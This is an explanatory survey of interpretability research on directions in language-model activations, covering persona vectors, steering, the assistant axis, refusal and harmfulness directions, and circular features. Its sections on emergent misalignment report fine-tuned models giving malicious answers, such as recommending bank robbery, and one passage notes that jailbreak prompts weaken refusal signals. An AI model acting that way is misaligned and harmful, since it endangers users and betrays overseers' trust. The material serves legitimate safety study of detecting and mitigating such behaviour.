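One question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet. An "evil" answer recommends keeping the cash and returning the wallet empty. The third step matters because a model may not follow the instruction, and its answer would then add noise to the average.

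The vector has three main uses. Researchers can monitor a model by calculating the component of its activations along the vector, either during a conversation or before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). They can screen training data for examples with an unusually large component, which are the most likely to teach the trait. They can also steer the model by adding or subtracting the vector while the model writes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scale the added vector to the typical length of the stream at the layer where they add it. If that length is 100, a strength of 0.1 gives an added vector of length 10.

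The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes work in which researchers made vectors for both ends of each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions and combined them by adding them together. The linear representation hypothesis predicts that vectors can be combined this way.

Persona vectors form very early in training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them from 17 published checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Vectors for some traits worked after only 0.22% of pretraining, the initial training on general text. The "evil" vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector barely worked even at the end. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could still steer the finished chat model. Chat training therefore seems to adjust dispositions the model has already learned to represent.

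The low cosine similarity also suggests that quite different vectors can produce the same trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) supports this with vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. The best role vectors reduced a measure of sycophancy 68% as much as a vector made to target sycophancy in a Gemma model, and 98% as much in a Qwen model, even though they had low cosine similarity with that vector. A steering result therefore cannot show that one vector is the model's own representation of sycophancy, although the different vectors may act through the same mechanism in later layers.

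### What else a persona vector changes

Subtracting a trait's vector while a model is in use can make its answers worse, so Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning instead. This is meant to keep fine-tuning from strengthening the trait. Suppose fitting the training examples requires a component of 5 along the trait's direction and the model supplies only 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to supply the other 4. If the researcher adds those 4 during training, the weights need little change, and the component returns to about 1 once the researcher stops adding the vector.

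Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*) tested it on two traits, sycophancy and hallucination (inventing facts). Fine-tuning on examples of a trait raised its measured expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the results of adding the vector at the highest strength they tried. The last two columns give the share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test, that the fine-tuned model complied with.

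| Trait | Model | Trait with steering | Harmful compliance without steering | Harmful compliance with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

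The hallucination vector affected compliance with harmful requests far more than hallucination. The usual checks would not have revealed this, because coherence held steady and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of steering strengths.

The side effect here was mostly an improvement. Fine-tuning on the hallucination examples had itself made the models much more willing to comply with harmful requests, and preventative steering may have blocked part of that increase along with the trait. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences such as the rise from 8.2% to 11.9% are uncertain. Results also differed between safety tests. In Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy steering left the HarmBench result unchanged but raised compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest from 42% to 59%.

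Subtracting the vectors from the original models during use reduced each trait to below 6% in every model and kept coherence above 89%, except for hallucination in Llama, where coherence fell to 40%. The results do not show which method is better, because one started from models with little of the trait and the other from models trained to show it.

### The assistant axis

A chat model normally presents itself as a helpful AI assistant, but it can also play other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that separates the assistant from these other characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

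They listed 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five instructions, giving 1,200 answers. They averaged the activations over the answers that expressed the role, and separately over answers the model gave as itself. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the roles differed most.

The first component was very similar in all three models. It ran from characters such as bards and ghosts at one end to consultants and reviewers at the other. The models' default assistant was 3% of the full range from the consultants' end. On the other leading components it was nearer the middle. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average for the other roles. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above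 0.71.

One axis captures only part of a persona. Explaining 70% of the differences between roles took 4 to 19 components, depending on the model. In ordinary chat, all the role components together accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the answer.

Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on another identity. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its name as Qwen. With steering, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that asked the models to play a harmful character.

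The axis apparently exists before a model is trained to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues took it from chat models and added it to base models, which have had only pretraining. The base models then described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people, and less often in religious or spiritual terms.

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to follow conversations of up to 15 turns, in which another AI model played the user. The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous turn. "Drift" may therefore be misleading, since the position seems to depend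 more on what the user has just written than on a tendency to keep moving in the same direction from earlier turns.

A model can be far from the assistant end without giving a harmful answer. When Lu and colleagues assigned Qwen a role and then asked it a harmful question, distance from the assistant end correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far away, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon.

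To limit the drift, they used activation capping, which changes an activation only if its component along the axis falls below a minimum τ:

new x = x − min(x·d − τ, 0) × d.

For x = (2, 1, 0) and d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the component is 2. With τ = 3, the component is 1 below τ, so the operation adds d once and raises the component to 3. If the component were 4, the operation would change nothing. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, reduced harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and τ by comparing many settings on the same measures, so the result on new prompts could be somewhat worse.

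### Misbehaviour that spreads from narrow training

Fine-tuning can also change a model's dispositions by accident. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites malicious answer rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

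A very small change to the weights is enough to cause it. A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W. In a rank-one change, W stays fixed and training learns only two vectors, a and b, so that with a constant s

new output = Wx + s × (a·x) × b.

If a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and s = 0.5, the rank-one change adds 0.5 × 2 × b, or (0.6, 0.8, 0), to the output for the input (2, 1, 0). The amount added may differ for another input, but it is always along b. The change works like a neuron without the nonlinear function, since a determines when it acts and b determines what it adds. Full fine-tuning of a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns can alter about 26 million numbers, while a rank-one change has 10,240.

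In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B by training a single rank-one change on risky financial advice. Adding multiples of one vector at one place in the model can therefore make it broadly misaligned. Later layers may turn that vector into changes along many directions, so the result does not show that misalignment itself is one-dimensional.

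Earlier work had reported that the learned vector changes direction abruptly during training, around the time misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues alternated training between bad and good advice. They saw an abrupt change only in the first phase, and found no consistent relation between these internal changes and the model's behaviour.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) argued that different harmful datasets push a model in nearly the same direction. For each dataset, they took the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers, and the resulting directions mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 with each other. According to *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a direction from one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 could remove misaligned behaviour from others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked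 for the attention heads that add to the direction and reported three locations shared by separately trained versions. On fixed texts, one version's activations at these locations could partly replace another's.

### Ten features for one kind of misbehaviour

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to search for the directions responsible for emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

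Their dictionary had 2.1 million entries, which they narrowed down in three steps.

1. Measure how much each entry's average activation rises after harmful fine-tuning, using 44 test questions, and keep the 1,000 entries with the largest increases.
2. Add each entry's vector to the original GPT-4o and measure how misaligned its answers become.
3. Adjust the strength for each entry so that no more than 10% of answers are incoherent, and keep the ten entries with the strongest effect.

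The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The increase in its activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the researchers' collection.

This feature could serve as an early warning. Its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became measurable when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. However, Wang and colleagues already knew which behaviour they were looking for. They could find the feature among the 100 largest increases without the test questions, but they still needed those questions to show that it affected misalignment.

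Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm or satire, and they have different effects. The toxic persona feature increased advice to break the law but not factual errors, while a satire feature did produce factual errors. Models trained on different data also activated different combinations of the ten features. A single misalignment score therefore doesn't distinguish between several kinds of behaviour, even if one direction can raise or lower it.

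### Is there a general misalignment direction?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, suspected that the directions were similar because the datasets were. Those datasets all consisted of people asking for advice, so they compared these with datasets in other formats. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04. In Qwen2.5-32B, rewriting the same medical advice as code gave a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.46 to the original.

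The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction from insecure-code training raised it to 15.28%. The two directions are almost perpendicular, so removing the second leaves the first nearly intact, but the reason for the increase is unclear. The published comparison did not test removing a random direction, which would show whether any similar disruption has this effect. Even so, the result contradicts the claim that one direction works for every misaligned model.

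Li and colleagues propose that the damage from harmful fine-tuning spreads to prompts that the original model represents similarly to the training data. They measured the distance between each test prompt and the average training prompt before the harmful fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, this distance had an average correlation of −0.73 with how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. In a separate comparison of four models, those that were only instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern, which is evidence against the idea that harmful fine-tuning simply activates a general evil persona.

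Nadaf found stronger evidence for a persona by identifying a subspace that exists in Qwen2.5-14B before the harmful training. Nadaf ran the same written answers through the model twice, first after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and then after one describing the speaker as cautious. Keeping the answers identical prevented differences in their wording from affecting the result, as they can with ordinary persona vectors. Nadaf kept four directions for each of four domains, including code. The domains' subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

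Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while adding a random vector of the same length produced none. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment, so the subspace seems to matter more for learning the behaviour than for producing it later.

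However, the model without the subspace also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data. Nadaf acknowledges that removing the subspace may have prevented the model from learning to give bad advice at all, in which case there was nothing to spread.

These findings can be reconciled with those of Li and colleagues. The three misaligned models that Nadaf compared had all learned from harmful advice, and Li and colleagues also found similar directions in models trained that way. A model may represent recklessness similarly across domains, but different training data may change its behaviour through different mechanisms.

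Nadaf also cites an experiment that supports the reasoning behind preventative steering. Subtracting a persona direction during harmful fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, presumably because training had to compensate for the subtraction and the excess remained afterwards. The experiment used one small model, with a single run for each condition.

### Two tests of emotion directions

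Whether a direction seems to matter also depends on what researchers measure after removing it. Two 2026 studies of emotion and sentiment reported very different figures on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews.

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, built an axis for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant something is). Radwan averaged a model's activations on about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, then took the direction along which the nine averages differed most. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, used labelled texts to make a direction for each of eight emotions, subtracting the average activation for the other seven emotions from the average for that emotion. The eight directions sum to zero, so they span seven dimensions.

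| | Radwan | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-3B |
| Target of the removal | one valence axis | seven-dimensional emotion subspace |
| Location | every layer and token | one layer, tokens of the review only |
| Source of the scored answer | a separate classifier trained on the unaltered model's activations | the model's own choice of "positive" or "negative" |
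| Loss of accuracy after full removal | 5.5 to 37.2 points | 1.5 and 4.2 points |
| Random comparison | at most 0.88 points lost | 0.66 and 0.57 points of extra loss with changes of equal size |

Radwan's largest drop was in Qwen3-8B, where the classifier's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 50.5%. This shows that the classifier depended on the axis, but not that the model did, because the model's own answer is not used in the score.

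Accuracy may have fallen even though the activations still contained information about sentiment. Suppose the classifier adds an activation's components along the valence axis and one other direction, and labels a review positive if the total exceeds 11. A positive review with components of 12 and 1 has a total of 13, and a negative one with components of 10 and −1 has a total of 9. Removing the valence axis leaves totals of 1 and −1, so the classifier labels both reviews negative and scores 50%, although a threshold of zero would still separate them. Removing random directions would rarely cause this problem, because activations usually have only a small average component along them. Retraining the classifier after the removal would test this explanation.

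Another of Radwan's results suggests caution. Adding the axis changed the sentiment of generated text in Llama and Mistral models but had no measurable effect in Qwen models, the family with the largest loss of accuracy.

Khan and colleagues' design can detect an effect on the model's answers, but their figures of under one point come from a weak intervention. Removing the whole emotion subspace changes the activations much more than removing a random subspace does. To make the comparison fair, they removed only as much of the emotion component as would change the activations equally. Their measurements on tweets imply that they typically removed about 40% of the component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one, so most of the emotion information remained.

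The effect also varied between datasets. On tweets, the matched removal lowered performance by 2.39 and 1.10 points more than random removal did, and full removal lowered it by more than 9 points in both models. The extra losses on tweets remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, while those on film reviews did not.

Khan and colleagues also trained classifiers on the eight emotion scores alone. These classified 81.9% and 79.1% of the film reviews correctly, so the subspace contains a lot of information about sentiment. Yet on a different sample of reviews, the models still answered 88.0% and 86.8% correctly after the subspace was completely removed at one layer. The models must have used information outside the subspace or recovered the removed information in later layers.

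In the earlier sentiment experiment, Tigges and colleagues removed a direction at every layer and scored the model's own answers, which combined the more informative parts of the two designs. Their result measures how much a model's answers depend on a direction more directly than either the 37.2-point loss or the losses of under one point.

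## How many dimensions a concept takes up

The statement that "a single direction" controls a behaviour can mean three things:

1. One direction is enough to change the behaviour.
2. No other direction can change it.
3. The underlying concept varies along one line, so a single number describes it fully.

Most of the experiments described so far test only whether one direction is enough. Researchers have since tested the other two claims, mainly on refusal and on concepts such as the days of the week.

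### Cones of directions

Arditi and colleagues found one direction that could produce or suppress refusal, but they did not search for others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient training to look for whole regions of directions that have the same effect. They call such a region a concept cone. A cone with n dimensions contains every direction of the form

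λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where no λ is negative,

and the vectors b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular. If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is a quarter of the plane. It includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), because subtracting b₂ would work against refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues counted a vector as a refusal direction if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and removing it reduced refusals of harmful requests without changing the answers to harmless ones. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and found working cones with up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As they added dimensions, the weakest directions in a cone became less effective. This happened faster in small models, possibly because their residual streams have fewer dimensions (1,536 in the smallest Qwen model they compared and 5,120 in the largest).

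Many directions can control refusal, but the model could still have only one refusal mechanism. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are an activation's components along b₁ and b₂, a later layer computes 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, and the model refuses if the total exceeds 1. An activation of (1, 1) gives 1.4, so the model refuses. Removing b₁ lowers the total to 0.8 and removing b₂ lowers it to 0.6, so either change prevents the refusal. Starting from (0, 0), adding b₁ twice gives 1.2 and adding b₂ twice gives 1.6, so either can cause a refusal. Every direction in the cone can control refusal in these ways, although the later layer takes a dot product with only one vector, (0.6, 0.8). In a larger space, five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine similarity of 0.45 with such a vector.

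Two perpendicular directions can also influence each other, because a neuron can respond to one and write to the other. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction weakened the difference-in-means direction in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the residual stream unchanged at every layer.

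They found several directions that nearly satisfied this condition and still affected refusal more than random vectors did, although each new one tended to have a weaker effect. This is better evidence for separate mechanisms than the cones, because refusal changed while the original direction stayed about as strong. However, they enforced the condition only at the last token of the prompt, so the directions may still interact elsewhere. They also trained every direction towards the same target responses, which they generated with the difference-in-means direction.

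### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

The yoga example does not show whether the added vector represents refusal or harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a different direction for each.

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting that follows the request. When the model mistakenly refused a harmless request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmless requests, but at the end of the prompt they resembled those for other refused requests. When it mistakenly accepted a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the first position and those for other accepted requests at the second. The model therefore seems to represent whether a request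 is harmful before it represents whether to refuse.

The difference in means between harmful and harmless requests at the earlier position gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone can't show what each one represents. To distinguish the two, the researchers described a user's request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a request about making a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

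The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing because the model gave an answer that would normally signal agreement, but the result for the refusal direction is less convincing. In the comments on a summary of the work, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" differs from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may mainly promote words the model uses to refuse, which can include "No". If so, the vector would favour "No" even if it also made the cake seem harmful, so the test could not detect that change.

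Some prompts that get around a model's safety training weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong, which is further evidence that the two are distinct. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 to detect harmful requests disguised by persuasive language, and classified 75% correctly. Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe requests, classified 17.8% correctly.

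### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as lacking information, being unable to do what the user asks, or being asked a question that assumes they have a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models. In Gemma 2 9B, cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or ability.

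The directions nevertheless had similar effects when Joad and colleagues added them to the activations. They used 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. In Gemma, every direction raised refusals to at least 92% in both groups. At these strengths the model refused almost everything, which makes any two directions look alike, but the directions also followed a similar pattern at lower strengths. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left refusals in Qwen at about 50%, the same as with no intervention.

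The directions differed more in the wording of the refusals they produced. Those for questions that treat the model as human made it stress that it is an AI, and those for incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion. Directions from one set of harmful requests made it give moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

Joad and colleagues explain this with SAE entries. Some were active for many kinds of refusal, while others were specific to one or a few kinds. A direction can therefore combine a shared core with a part of its own:

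v₁ = (0.71, 0.71, 0)

v₂ = (0.71, 0, 0.71).

The first entry is the shared core, and the other two affect the style of the refusal. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the range found in Gemma. If a later layer uses only the first entry to determine whether the model refuses, adding either vector has the same effect on whether it refuses.

Removing a direction had a less uniform effect. After Joad and colleagues removed the safety-refusal direction, the models still refused about 30–50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond their abilities or based on treating them as human. No single direction was therefore necessary for every kind of refusal, although almost any of them was enough to cause one. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports a compatible result, that the direction for refusing harmful requests was much the same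 across tasks, while mistaken refusals of harmless requests were mixed in with ordinary answers to the same task.

### Days on a circle

In all these refusal experiments, the position along each direction is still a single number, and changing it makes refusal more or less likely. Other concepts may need at least two dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such concepts.

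Two dimensions are not enough evidence by themselves, because two unrelated one-dimensional concepts also take up a plane. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that meet either of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b). Latitude and longitude are a rough example.
- The inputs fall into two separate groups, and b is always zero in one of them. Breeds of dog would fit this if each breed had its own direction and only one was active at a time.

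A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves this. Real data rarely fit either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely a feature meets each one. For independence, they calculate how much information one coordinate gives about the other, using the rotation that makes this amount smallest. For the second condition, they find the largest share of points that lie close to a single line.

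Engels and colleagues grouped similar SAE entries from GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and ranked the clusters by these measures. The days of the week came 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. The days, years and months each formed a circle in the correct order. Few of the other high-ranking clusters had a clear interpretation, and they do not know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

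A circle suits the days because they repeat. If Monday is at 0 degrees, each later day is another 360/7, or 51.4, degrees around the circle, and adding n days means rotating by n × 51.4 degrees. A rotation by an angle θ turns the point (x, y) into

(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ).

Monday is at (1, 0). Adding three days rotates it by 154.3 degrees to (cos 154.3°, sin 154.3°) = (−0.90, 0.43), which is Thursday. Saturday is at 257.1 degrees, so adding three days gives 411.4 degrees, which is the same angle as 51.4 degrees, or Tuesday. On a line from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, Saturday plus three would be 8, which doesn't correspond to any day.

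To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 similar questions about months correctly. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so having a circular representation isn't enough for a model to do this arithmetic.

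The intervention had three steps.

1. At the word for the day, take the five directions along which the activations vary most, and find the plane within them where the days best fit a circle.
2. Replace the point for the day in the prompt with the point for another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average.
3. Measure how far the logits move from the original answer towards the answer for the new day.

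In early layers, changing only the two dimensions that contain the circle worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day. In tests with points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle. So these two dimensions carry nearly all the information about the day that the model uses for the task.

### Does the model rotate the circle?

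The intervention shows that the model gets the day from the circle, but it doesn't show how the model adds three days. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds days and months as ordinary numbers instead of rotating the circle. When asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

Researchers identified the subspace that carries the result at the last token, around layer 18, and copied its contents between prompts. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months usually made the model answer "February". Copying from a question about August into an addition problem made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. When the model got a question about months wrong, the copied number was still the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the error often came from converting the number to a month.

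The errors are also evidence against rotation, which would work equally well anywhere on the circle. The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent by how many times the sum passes the end of the cycle.

| Task | Sum stays within the cycle | Passes the end once | Passes the end twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Weekdays | 95.2 | 87.8 | 25.0 |
| Hours | 100 | 81.1 | 17.8 |

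Feucht and colleagues did find circles in the addition itself, but these represent numbers. On a circle that repeats every 10, for instance, 14 is at the same point as 4 and 24, so the angle gives the last digit. Other circles repeat every 2, 5, 20, 50 or 100. Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero cut it only to 86%.

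### A ring or seven points

If the circle represents time continuously, the points between two days should correspond to times between them. In the Anthropic note on linearity, Olah suggested that if midnight on Tuesday lay between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be a reason to treat the days as one continuous feature rather than a collection of directions. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of this in Mistral, where "very early on" moved a day's position on the circle towards the previous day and "very late on" moved it towards the next.

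Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Stating the time moved a day's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved it by a similar amount. When they moved the activation halfway to the next day in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size along a direction outside the circle made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so the model represents time of day mostly outside the circle.

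When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations moved towards the centre but stayed near the line for one of the two days, so they did not fill the gaps between days either. With evenly balanced wording, they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence gave a definite day. In ordinary web text, the days also formed seven clusters once Gupta and colleagues subtracted the effect of the preceding words.

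The days therefore look like seven directions that share a plane. Neighbouring days on an ideal circle have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so the directions are far from independent. Treating them as seven unrelated concepts would miss their order. But seven points are a weaker example of an irreducible feature than a continuous ring, since a line can pass through two of them. Continuous concepts, such as colour, may behave differently.

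### Two dimensions for truth

Truth seems to take up two dimensions. Classifiers that detect true statements often fail on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Spain". *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) traced this failure to a two-dimensional subspace. One direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The other also separates them, but the two sides are swapped for negated statements.

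Suppose, for example, that the second direction has twice the effect of the first.

| Statement | Activation |
|---|---|
| True, not negated | (1, 2) |
| False, not negated | (−1, −2) |
| True, negated | (1, −2) |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) |

The difference in means for the statements without negation points along (1, 2). Its dot product with the true negated statement is 1 − 4 = −3, and with the false one it is 3, so a classifier based on it gets every negated statement wrong. The difference in means for all four kinds of statement is (2, 0), which classifies them all correctly. This may be why the truth direction that Marks and Tegmark learned from statements and their negations worked on new topics.

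*Truth is Universal* reports the same structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, and 94% accuracy on simple statements for a classifier based on it. Unlike the two coordinates of a circle, these two are independent if the four kinds of statement are equally common, so the subspace is reducible by Engels and colleagues' definition. In this simplified picture, truth varies along one dimension, and the other represents a combination of truth and negation.

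### When size carries the information

Circles and planes still obey Olah's addition and scaling rules, but a representation that used a vector's length to distinguish things would not. Csordás, Potts and colleagues found such a representation in small recurrent networks (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024).

The networks had to memorise a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest, with 48 or 64 hidden units, distinguished the positions in the sequence by the size of the stored vectors instead of their directions. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because the tokens form layers of different sizes.

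A simplified version uses two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The network stores the first token at full size, the second at a tenth and the third at a hundredth. The sequence A, B, A becomes

(1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

The larger entry shows that the first token is A. Subtracting A at full size leaves (0.01, 0.1), so the second token is B. Subtracting B at a tenth leaves (0.01, 0), so the third is A. Each later token becomes readable only after the network has subtracted the tokens stored at larger sizes.

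No single direction identifies the second token. When that token is A, the first entry of the stored vector is about 0.1 or 1.1, depending on the first token. When it is B, the first entry is about 0 or 1. From smallest to largest, these values belong to B, A, B and A, so no threshold can separate A from B. The second entry adds no information, because the two entries always add up to 1.11.

Onion representations are a more serious counterexample than the circles, which a researcher can handle by patching a plane instead of a direction. In an onion representation, no subspace holds the second token separately from the others, so patching or removing a subspace cannot change that token alone. But the evidence comes from tiny networks on an artificial task. Networks with 128 or more hidden units learned a separate linear subspace for each position, although their representations were also compatible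 with the onion mechanism. Large language models have far more hidden units, which may make such compression unnecessary.

### What "low-dimensional" can still mean

Saying that a concept takes up a few dimensions out of thousands is a weaker claim than saying it takes up one, but it is still a strong claim. Even a five-dimensional refusal cone takes up only about 0.3% of the dimensions in a residual stream of 1,536, and the plane for the days of the week takes up just two dimensions.

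These numbers depend on the search as well as the model. Feucht and colleagues tried subspaces with up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and addition. The largest size they allowed usually gave the best result, so the model may use more dimensions than they report. But a larger subspace can also fit chance features of the training prompts, as happened with the sentiment direction, so a better score on those prompts would not show how many dimensions the concept needs.

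A concept that takes up few dimensions can still be hard to read or change. In the onion example, all eight three-token sequences lie on one line, but no dot product with a threshold can recover the second token.

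## Whether a successful intervention shows what the model itself uses

Researchers usually intervene on a direction to find out how the model works when nobody is intervening. The argument has three steps.

1. Changing the activations along a direction changes a behaviour.
2. The change is specific, so the direction affects little else.
3. Therefore, the model ordinarily uses that direction to produce the behaviour.

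Experiments can establish the first two statements, but the third doesn't follow from them, because intervening on a component can produce a behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that component to produce it. Removing a component may also change nothing even when the model does use it, because later layers may make up for the loss.

### Waking a dormant coordinate

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how patching a direction can change the output through a pathway that is inactive in a normal run. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later component uses it. The second can change the answer, but it is 0 on every ordinary input. The concept normally reaches the output by a route outside this layer.

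A researcher now patches along d = (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71), from an input with the concept, (1, 0), into an input without it, (−1, 0). The two components along d are 0.71 and −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41 × d, which is (1, 1):

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, and the answer changes as if the concept were present. Other patches between the same two inputs have no effect.

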